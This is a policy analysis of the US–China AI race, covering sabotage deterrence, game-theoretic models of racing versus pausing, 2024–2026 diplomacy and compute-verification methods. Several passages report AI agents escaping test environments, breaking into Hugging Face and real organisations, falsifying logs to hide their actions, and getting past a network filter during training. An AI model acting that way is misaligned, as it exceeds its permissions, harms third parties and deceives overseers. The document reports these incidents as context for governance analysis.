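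Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued in a 2025 RAND commentary that comparing MAIM to nuclear deterrence is misleading. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, when it has little left to lose. Under MAIM, a state has to attack first, in peacetime, because of something its rival might soon invent. A nuclear-armed rival may doubt that anyone would carry out such a threat. Mazarr prefers the mutual restraint he proposes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

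In "Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work", Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that governments could see a rival's progress clearly enough to know when to sabotage it, or that sabotage would reliably stop it.

Even good intelligence might produce mostly false alarms. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a rival makes a real attempt at superintelligence, that spies detect 80% of real attempts, and that in years without one they wrongly report an attempt 5% of the time. The chance of a correct alarm in a given year is then 1.6%, and the chance of a false one is 4.9%. About three-quarters of alarms would be false, so a state that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that was not making an attempt.

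David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is more sympathetic. He thinks MAIM could work if states changed it, mainly by choosing limits that rivals can observe and that a project would cross well before it became dangerous. A limit on the number of chips in one training run, for example, would be easier to check than a limit on how far a laboratory had automated its research. It would also be more restrictive, because it would block some harmless training runs.

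The scheme's supporters reply that sabotage is likely anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, governments can only choose between improvised sabotage and sabotage with some agreed limits. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney restates the argument as three claims and reviews the grounds for each. The claim that a threatened state would try to stop its rival is probably the strongest. It is much less clear that the attempt would work, or that the target would then give up rather than hide its next project.

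MAIM also conflicts with the advice to make AI projects more resilient. MAIM works only if each side leaves its data centres vulnerable, whereas Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy would protect them. If a well-protected data centre contained the feared capability, an enemy would have lost its easiest way to stop it and might consider a more violent one.

Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues describes three ways a state can discourage attacks on its AI projects: protecting them, threatening to retaliate, or rewarding the rival for leaving them alone, for instance by sharing technology. The threat of retaliation works badly against secret sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. The AI agents that escaped from American test environments in 2026 make it harder to assign blame. If one of them damaged a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would have to guess whether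 it was an accident.

### Would a nuclear power attack?

The most extreme measure is a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask when AGI might tempt a state to make one. In a passage quoted in Clark's *Import AI 430* (2025), they find the risk highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if leaders also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's advantage to last. Almost the same beliefs make racing attractive. As Katzke and Futerman point out, someone who holds them should also expect a race to make war between great powers more likely.

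The destruction a nuclear war would cause is the most obvious reason not to attack a rival, but states have also held back when they had much less to fear. In 1963 and 1964, American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites before it could test a bomb, and asked whether the Soviet Union might help. Although the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb a month later. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq responded with a larger secret weapons programme.

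An attack on data centres might gain little time. Developers can keep copies of a trained model in many places, so the attack would mainly destroy chips. If the stock of chips doubles every nine months, as sales of computing power do, destroying half of America's chips would set the country back by about nine months. The attack would also start a war with a nuclear power and give it strong reason to finish its AI project and use the result.

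According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty might make pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. In the commitment problem, leaders can only guess p₂. A leader choosing between a certain war and a possible catastrophe therefore has good reason to wait for better information, and may wait until it is too late to act.

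This could change if leaders came to believe that a rival was about to neutralise their nuclear weapons. Fearon doubts that AI could do this, but Mueller argues that the fear of it could be enough, and Brundage warns in the same volume of an "imperative to strike first". Rendall and colleagues add that a weaker state losing ground might let machines decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. That could discourage a surprise attack, but a software error could then start a war.

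Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period of ambiguity before AGI, so a fast and open race could be safer than a slow one. Such a race may lead to fewer misunderstandings. But in Fearon's model, a sudden jump in power causes war, and slower change gives states time to adjust their bargains. A fast race would be safer only if the winner could reassure everyone else, and the commitment problem makes that difficult.

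### Taiwan

China could slow American AI without attacking the United States. American AI depends on the chipmaker TSMC, which has most of its advanced factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A blockade or invasion could stop those factories. If the world's stock of AI chips would otherwise keep doubling every nine months, a two-year halt would leave American companies with about a sixth of the computing power they had expected. That is far more damage than an attack on a few data centres could do.

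American policy has made this option less damaging for China. It bars TSMC from making the best AI chips for Chinese companies, so they would lose less than American companies if TSMC's factories closed.

Even so, chips alone would be a poor reason for China to attack Taiwan. American companies would keep the chips they already have, and at Huawei's current production rate China would need many years to match them. China's factories also use huge numbers of ordinary Taiwanese chips, and a blockade could lead to war with the United States. China's claim to the island is decades older than the AI race and would probably matter far more in any decision.

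TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, which reduces what China could gain by closing the factories in Taiwan. But the move also gives the United States one less reason to defend the island, so it could make an attack more or less likely.

A war over Taiwan, even if it began for reasons unrelated to AI, would weaken the deterrent against attacking a rival's AI data centres. The superpowers would already be suffering much of the harm that now discourages them from attacking each other, and a data centre helping to choose military targets would look like an ordinary military target.

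## When pausing serves a state better than racing

If the danger is large enough compared with the prize, a state would hold back if it expected its rival to do the same. In some models, a state does best by pausing even if its rival doesn't. People who call the race unavoidable usually assume a different game, in which each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. If they are right, two governments that both dread the outcome will race anyway.

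### Two games that look alike

If racing is always the better choice for each side, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a game the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. If each side will hold back when the other does, it is a trust dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a single model to show when each applies.

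Two countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating, which means giving less priority to reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a lower chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c, which covers misuse, war and loss of control.

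Suppose A is 10, B is 2, x is 25% and c is 1. (These numbers are invented.) The table gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| c = 1 | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **US races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. It therefore races in either case, and so does China. Both end up with 5, although each would have got 6 if both had held back.

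Now suppose c is 3 and nothing else changes.

| c = 3 | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

The United States still prefers to race if China races, but it now prefers to hold back if China does. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither country can gain by changing its choice alone.

In the first game, even if Washington proved that it was holding back, Beijing would race and collect a payoff of 7. Only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing, could stop Beijing. In the second game, the same proof would persuade Beijing to hold back too.

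The proof does not have to be perfect. With c at 3, the United States should hold back if it thinks China is more than two-thirds likely to do so. More generally, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the value to a country of increasing its chance of being first by accelerating, which is 2 in both tables. In a trust dilemma, dividing this value by c gives how likely the rival must be to hold back for pausing to be worthwhile. If c were 20, a 10% chance would be enough.

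### Timelines and beliefs

Countries can also change their minds while they wait for AGI, so Abraham and colleagues add a version with many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Suppose both countries agree to hold back, but if either cheats, both race from the next round on.

When c is 1, a country that cheats gains the extra 2 only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. But it loses 1 whenever AGI arrives, because by then at least one country is racing. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the expected gain from cheating is 0.2, which is less than the loss of 1. If the chance is 60%, the expected gain is 1.2, and cheating is worthwhile. Long timelines can therefore sustain an agreement that would fail if the countries chose only once. Quick detection helps in the same way, because a round is the time a rival needs to notice and respond.

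*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats detection speed as a separate factor in the decision to race. An agreement is worth 1 to each side, and a catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose winning a race is worth 2, losing is worth 0, and the race has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe. If cheating is detected at once, the cheating side has about a 50% chance of winning a race that avoids catastrophe. Its expected value is then 0.85, less than the 1 it would get by keeping the agreement. If slow detection raises that chance to 90%, the expected value rises to 1.53, and cheating becomes the better choice.

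A long wait for AGI does not always favour restraint, however. In the RAND model, countries also earn something from ordinary AI in each round, so a long wait favours whichever pace earns more, steady or accelerated. In the simpler version, each country chooses one pace and keeps to it, and AGI is 10% likely in each round. If acceleration earns 0.1 more per round, c has to exceed 2.9 instead of 2 before mutual restraint is stable. AI companies now earn a lot by releasing better models quickly, so the case in which acceleration earns more may be the more realistic one.

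Root (2026), another RAND author, is less hopeful about repetition. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, he begins with a one-off game in which the superpowers sabotage each other, and finds that repeating it makes the competition worse. Powerful new weapons and the option of striking first also make it worse. Conditions for cooperation could appear only when he adds risks to everyone that accumulate over time.

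Governments' beliefs about the danger matter as much as the danger itself. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. Suppose instead that Washington thinks c is 3 and Beijing thinks it is 1. Beijing races whatever Washington does. If Washington knows this, it races too, because 3 is better than 1. One optimistic government is enough to start a race, so a state that fears loss of control has a selfish reason to share its evidence with its rival.

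### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should conclude that the superpowers are in a trust dilemma. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. On those assumptions, racing makes both war and loss of control more likely.

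A state that raced would risk war unless its rival did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought it could win. Racing would be dangerous even if the system obeyed its owners. The few people in command of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and army as over its rivals, and could carry out a coup. In the United States, this might end democracy even if the project was meant to protect it from China.

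Katzke and Futerman base their case for restraint on each country's own interests. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. The United States considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Even an agreement with serious gaps would reverse that decision if it cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10%. Two entries in their illustrative payoff table seem to be swapped. With those corrected, a state should hold back if its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same.

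In a trust dilemma, a state must prefer mutual restraint both to mutual racing and to racing alone. Katzke and Futerman suggest that even a mild preference for a world without superintelligence is enough to create one. Their argument has a gap, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.

A state that wants only security prefers to stop if its rival stops, because it then has nothing to gain by running the risk. A state that also wants to dominate others, or to get very rich, might carry on. The argument works well against Aschenbrenner, whose case for racing is mostly about fear of China, and less well against a president who wants "global technological dominance".

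*Against racing to AGI* adds that the main benefit of winning the race is preventing an adversary from becoming dominant, and that an agreement could also do this.

### How bad would loss of control have to be?

Whether a state does better to pause or to race depends on how the danger compares with the prize. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates where the better choice switches from one to the other. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe.

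Two states each choose whether to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1. If the winner's AI escapes control, both states lose C. A C of 4 means that the catastrophe is four times as bad as a safe win is good.

A state that races adds 0.15 to its capability, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses and still wins does so safely. Finally, a noise term, σ, makes the result less predictable. If one state is ahead by d after counting any boost from racing, its chance of winning is

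1/(1 + e^(−d/σ)).

With noise at 0.1, a state that races against an equally capable rival that pauses wins 82% of the time.

The 15% is a reasonable choice from the range of estimates in surveys of AI researchers, but nobody has measured it. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Respondents to an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%.

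The table gives one state's expected payoff when the two are level, W is 1 and noise is 0.1.

| C | Both pause | It pauses, rival races | It races, rival pauses | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 4 | 0.50 | −0.31 | 0.20 | −0.18 | Both pausing and both racing are stable |
| 10 | 0.50 | −1.04 | −0.53 | −1.08 | Pausing is best whatever the rival does |

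The changes come at about C = 1.59 and C = 8.86. Between those values the states are in a trust dilemma. If C is 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79% confident that its rival will, but if C is 4, 31% is enough.

If W falls to 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.81 and 5.91, because losing safely is less bad. Sharing the benefits of AI with the loser could therefore make it easier to agree to a pause, provided the loser believed the offer.

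A state with a large lead can do better by pausing, even if its rival races. Suppose one state leads by 0.3, C is 2, W is 1 and noise is 0.1. The leader pauses and the follower races. Pausing cuts the leader's chance of winning from 95% to 82%, but the leader no longer risks causing a catastrophe itself. Its expected payoff is 0.76, compared with 0.51 if it raced too. The follower races because this raises its chance of winning from 5% to 18%. It would pause only if C were above about 3.9.

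This result contradicts the usual American argument that the leader must not slow down while China continues. However, it holds only if the lead is big enough. With a lead of 0.1 and the same C, both states race. Nobody knows how to convert China's lag of several months into the model's units, so it is hard to say which case applies to the United States.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also find that a leader may wait while its follower races. They model two firms but think the results might apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and danger arises only when the best AI gets ahead of it. A leader can keep to the pace of safety research until its follower catches up, after which the two share the frontier and both keep to that pace.

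That works only if the follower slows down once it has caught up. When the danger is low, firms race; when it is moderate, they may race or keep to the safe pace; and when it is high, racing at full speed is no longer stable. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, while secrecy makes it harder because a firm that hides its newest models can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. When the danger is moderate, a long enough delay in revealing new models makes the safe pace unsustainable.

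### What happens during a pause

Roussel and colleagues describe the noise in their model as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but it measures only uncertainty about who will win, because one side always wins, even if both pause. When they double the noise to 0.2, the thresholds for evenly matched states fall to about 0.76 and 2.16, because the extra speed from racing is less likely to decide the result. This result does not support their conclusion that doubt about the technology encourages restraint. Such doubt would reduce the expected prize and the expected danger equally, as in the earlier decision rule, so the thresholds would not change unless racing also cost money.

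Their pause is also an odd kind of moratorium. It is really a slower and perfectly safe race, which one of two level states has a 50% chance of losing. Suppose instead that nobody builds superintelligence while both states pause, and that each values this situation at M. If a state that races alone is certain to succeed, it can expect 0.85 − 0.15C, so it should keep the pause if

C > (0.85 − M)/0.15.

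C has to be above 2.33 if M is 0.5, but 0.34 is enough if M is 0.8. A state that values security as highly as victory has an M of 1 and should keep the pause whatever C is. Katzke and Futerman have this kind of state in mind, so this version supports their conclusion better than the original model does.

But it gives a state no reason to pause alone if its rival will succeed anyway, which is Tan's point about shared risk. When C is above 8.86, pausing is best whatever the rival does, but only if a paused state still has some chance of winning safely. In RAND's model, too, a country should always race if its rival does.

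Pausing alone could still make sense if a second project added to the danger. Suppose the loser's AI could also escape, and each project had an independent 15% risk. Two projects would have a combined risk of about 28%. With W at 1 and the states level, pausing while the rival raced would be better than racing if C exceeded about 2.8. A government deciding whether to pause alone therefore needs to know both how dangerous the race is overall and how much its own project adds to that danger.

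### What Europe would change

A third competitor makes trust harder. In the earlier example with c at 3, each country needed to be two-thirds confident in its rival. If the United States thinks China and Europe are each 80% likely to hold back, and that their decisions are independent, the chance that both will hold back is 64%. That is below two-thirds, so a deal that would have worked with either one alone fails. Roussel and colleagues also expect that adding players leaves less room for a moratorium.

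Europe has little chance of winning and may have less reason to try. If an American victory would harm Europe much less than it would harm China, Europe's W is low. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state far behind a paused leader races until C reaches about 4.2 if its W is 1, but only until about 0.6 if its W is 0.3. Abraham and colleagues add that a country might gain by coming second and using what the leader learned, and they cite a proposal for such a European strategy. If coming second were better than coming first, Europe would have no reason to race.

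Europe could be more useful by changing the payoffs for the other two. In the first table, racing is always the better choice. Suppose Europe could impose a penalty of 1.5 on any country that raced, by closing its market or withholding chipmaking equipment. Racing alone would bring 5.5 instead of 7, which is less than the 6 from mutual restraint. Mutual racing would bring 3.5, still more than the 3 from holding back alone. The prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma, and reassurance could begin to work. But the threat would have to be credible against both superpowers, and Europe's dependence on American AI makes that doubtful.

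### Do leaders think loss of control is that bad?

A high C affects policy only if leaders believe that C is high. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Later that year, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park that raised concerns about catastrophic risks. In May 2024, 11 countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

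This evidence is rather old, and American policy has since moved the other way. One of their examples is President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump has cancelled. They also cite polls, but a government can ignore voters' fears if few people choose a president for that reason. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. They add that this complacency might make a preventive war less likely but would also lead states to underestimate the danger of losing control.

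Leaders can also accept that a catastrophe would be terrible but think it unlikely. Suppose they believe racing brings the same gain in speed with a 5% risk instead of 15%. If the states are level, W is 1 and noise is 0.1, the C needed for a stable mutual pause rises from 1.59 to about 6.8. Evidence about the size of the risk could therefore change policy even if everyone already agreed how bad a catastrophe would be.

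Some leaders may also think defeat would be just as bad as loss of control. If W is 1, a safe loss is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C, then C is zero for these leaders. Someone who believes that a Chinese victory would mean permanent dictatorship could hold this view while taking the danger of AI very seriously. Warnings about extinction would not by themselves change that person's mind. An agreement might, but only if it reliably stopped China from building superintelligence, because China could still win a slower race.

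## Talks, verification and pauses in practice

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to keep talking about AI and to warn each other about accidents, but neither had agreed to limit the AI it builds. Any limit would need verification, meaning a way for each side to check that the other was complying. Some verification methods exist, but no two rival states have yet used them on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have paused some of their own work, which provides a little evidence about restraint, though more about companies than governments.

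### Geneva and Peru

Presidents Biden and Xi discussed the dangers of AI when they met in California in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up an emergency line between the two capitals. The governments arranged talks in Geneva for May 2024.

The Americans sent a large delegation and wanted to discuss AI escaping human control. Four people who attended said the Chinese treated this as an academic question and soon turned to export controls. Neither side got what it wanted. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

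China is behind, so its suspicion is understandable. If both governments had capped the size of their largest models in 2024, the United States would have kept its lead in chips, and China would have given up its chance to catch up. Some Americans worry instead that a deal would favor China. Washington now thinks it gave away too much when China joined the World Trade Organization, and again when the Obama administration negotiated with Beijing over hacking. Daniel Remler, an American who took part in the Geneva talks, also doubts that China is as uninterested in AGI as it claims.

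In Peru that November, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's account. The Los Angeles Times describes this as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a much broader promise. Under the published wording, a military could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend targets, as long as a person decided whether to launch.

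The promise probably required little change from either side, since neither had announced any plan to let a machine start a nuclear war. Sullivan valued it mainly as proof that the two governments could agree on something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but found the team not particularly interested.

### What Mythos changed

Anthropic's Mythos model changed the administration's mind in the spring of 2026. Officials in Washington and Beijing were alarmed by how well it could break into computer systems, and before Trump's visit to China in May they quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency line. According to Remler, many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair".

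The White House was looking for a way to communicate, a much smaller step than limiting AI. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said at the time that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks on governing AI because they thought the winner would take everything. After the visit, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

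In July, Reuters reported plans for the first official AI talks of Trump's presidency, with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, leading the American side (Quartz (2026)). He was an awkward choice for talks about safety, since his department later helped direct the November rule against renting chips to Chinese companies. According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected it to tighten its controls anyway, which it later did.

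### The September agreement

Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House on 24 September while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Two days later, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and said they would speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

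The two governments described the rest of the agreement differently. According to Yeni Safak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next round expected by November, and claimed that both sides would use the term "super intelligence". China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reports that Beijing's account of the talks emphasized jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI.

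China also wanted recognition as an equal. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said fairness between the two countries included "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", a condition that would rule out racing for the feared capability. His remarks appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a supplement supplied by Chinese state media. Trump did not adopt this definition, and his government still treated American leadership as the goal.

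The incident channel is the most practical result so far. If an AI agent from an American laboratory escaped during a test and shut down a hospital in Chengdu, Beijing might mistake this for an attack, and an early call from Washington could prevent retaliation. Paul Triolo, the technology policy consultant, told VOA that the two governments would likely use the channel if an agent broke into websites in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

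Governments could learn the cause of an AI incident too late to explain it promptly to each other. From 11 to 13 July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. If the target had been Chinese, Washington would have had no explanation to give Beijing for a week.

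A government that warns of an escaped agent also reveals something about what its best models can do and how well it controls them. Triolo therefore expects the channel to last only if both sides protect the information they receive. Even then, a state could call a deliberate attack an accident.

### What was agreed in Shenzhen

Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. Xi called for the two countries to guard together against the risks of AI and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The United States had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option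 to contain chip row* appeared.

The next day, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed on something more specific, that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But in the same interview he spoke only of "major" military operations. A rule limited to those might cover only the order to begin an invasion, leaving out a drone's choice of which truck to hit, which a rule for every decision would cover.

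VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither version was in any written statement released after the talks. Trump and Xi also signed a declaration with President Putin of Russia that day, but none of the four points in Xinhua's text of it, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), concerns AI. Trump said only that he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

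| Meeting | What the governments published | What officials said separately |
|---|---|---|
| Peru, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Sullivan: it showed that the two could agree on something about AI |
| Beijing, May 2026 | China: the governments will hold a dialogue on AI | A US official, beforehand: Washington wants a channel of communication |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Wang: neither side should seek absolute advantage |
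| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China: more cooperation on AI, which must stay under human control | Bessent: humans must be involved in military decisions |

Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but an unwritten understanding is easier to forget or deny than a written one. Chinese generals have no text to consult, and an American president could ignore the understanding without breaking a published promise. Neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

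The understanding would also be weak as written unless it defined "involved". An officer who has ten seconds to approve each target an AI picks is involved, but he might approve all of them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI in order to decide faster than its enemies. He said commanders under pressure could come to rely on the AI's recommendations unless governments clearly define what people must decide. American forces are also tempted to rely on AI for speed.

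### Miami, and Europe's place at the table

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit at Trump's golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December. The American hosts have narrowed the G20's work, and AI is now part of one of its three main themes. But they are treating AI mostly as a source of growth, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. Sources quoted in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) thought the Americans saw the summit largely as a setting for the two presidents to meet. Tariffs are likely to be the presidents' most urgent business, since the trade truce ends on 10 January.

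Europe has taken no part in the talks between the superpowers. The first round was held in Switzerland, which is outside the EU. Europeans were also absent from the three meetings of 2026, although Russia joined the last one. The new incident channel would not cover an American AI agent breaking into a Portuguese hospital unless the incident also affected China.

Europe does take part in larger gatherings. Britain hosted both the United States and China at Bletchley in 2023, and the EU is a member of the G20, as Gândul's *Trump confirmă participarea Rusiei la summitul G20 de la Miami* (2026) notes. Britain will take over the G20 presidency in 2027, according to The Insider's *Трамп исключил глав МВФ и Всемирного банка из числа участников саммита G20* (2026), and could put AI safety back on the agenda. The EU could also offer Washington and Beijing the incident reports that its AI Act already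 requires from developers.

### What a state could check

None of the promises made so far would be easy to verify. An inspector could watch an army's command centre all day and see officers approving decisions, but the army could change the software that night. Promises about building AI are easier to check, because training a frontier model takes many chips and a lot of electricity. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) concludes that states could verify many possible agreements without speculative advances in technology.

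Suppose two states banned any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations. A chip that does 400 trillion useful calculations a second would take about 2.9 million days to reach that limit, so a laboratory would need 29,000 chips to finish in 100 days. The chips and their cooling might use around 40 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites could spot the building, its power lines and the heat it gives off.

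Power use reveals little that a rival does not already know, but it would not show whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one for customers. A company would want to keep serving customers during a pause in training, so its power use might hardly change. A laboratory could also split a forbidden training run among several smaller sites, although this would slow the run.

Counting chips would show how much computing power each side has. Only a few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could compare their production records with the chips that each state declares. The counts would be fairly accurate for new chips and less accurate for those already sold. Smugglers may have taken about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, almost five times as many as the forbidden run in this example needs. Beijing would have to admit to having them or leave them off its declaration.

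Inspectors would then visit data centres to check the declarations. They could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 5% of the chips in a building were undeclared, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Even perfect checks of declared data centres would not reveal secret ones, so inspectors would also need satellite pictures, electricity records and people willing to report cheating.

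Besides power use, site visits would reveal how a company connects its chips, which suppliers it uses and where the building is easiest to damage. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right that rivals may sabotage each other's projects, a rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets. China might be especially reluctant to show Washington exactly how short of chips it is.

Inspectors could monitor the cables between chips to find out what the chips are doing. Thousands of chips usually exchange data constantly to train one large model, while a model answering customers can run on small, separate groups of chips. A device that measured the traffic without reading it could distinguish the two uses in many cases, and would reveal only the size and timing of the work. Engineers would first have to build a device that both governments trusted, since each would suspect the other of hiding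 a spying tool inside it.

This method works less well on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward its successes, because much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, and that looks a lot like serving customers. Laboratories now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so a treaty that covered only traditional training runs would miss an important way of making models more capable.

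The most thorough check would be to repeat part of the training. A developer would save copies of the model as it trained, along with a record of the data and settings used between one copy and the next. Inspectors would rerun a few stretches chosen at random and see whether they got the same result. Small differences between chips would make an exact match difficult, and this method has not been tested on a frontier model with a rival government observing.

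This check would also reveal the most, because data and training methods are among a laboratory's most valuable secrets, and a rival that learned them could catch up faster. The inspectors could work in a sealed building that both sides controlled and take away only a finding on whether the records were accurate. Each side would still have to trust that the other had not tampered with the equipment.

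| Method | What it can show | Readiness | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and heat | A large data centre is running | Ready | Its location and rough size |
| Chip counts | How much compute a state has | Ready for new chips, poor for old or smuggled ones | Total capacity, suppliers and shortages |
| Site inspection | Whether the declaration is true for that site | Ready if the state lets inspectors in | Layout, equipment and weak points |
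| Monitoring cables | Whether many chips are working on one job | Needs trusted devices and field tests | Size and timing of the work |
| Repeating part of a training run | Whether the developer's records are honest | Still research | Methods and data, unless inspectors work in a sealed site |

The verification methods that are ready could support a simple agreement, such as a limit on the number of chips at one site. They would be less useful against what people fear most, an AI that improves itself, because a laboratory could build one with a better algorithm on chips that inspectors had already counted. A strict limit on total compute would slow such research, but both countries would also have to give up a lot of ordinary AI.

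Governments that might want an agreement in 2028 would therefore have to start building and testing the equipment well before then. Europe could help even without a place at the negotiations. ASML knows a great deal about the factories that use its machines, and British testers already work with American laboratories. But China might not accept them as neutral, given the Dutch limits on ASML's sales.

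### The companies' own pauses

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack by pausing part of its training. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, Axios reported on 18 August 2026. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It did so after its models had broken into real organisations during badly configured tests.

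Competitors kept releasing models while OpenAI's largest run was paused. Elon Musk's AI company released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and DeepSeek released an experimental version of V4 Flash on 21 August. But OpenAI lost little, because it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting the run.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the decision to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according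 to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the incident, and it led the Intelligence Index by the end of the month. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra ready by 17 November, so at least part of its pause had ended within eight weeks.

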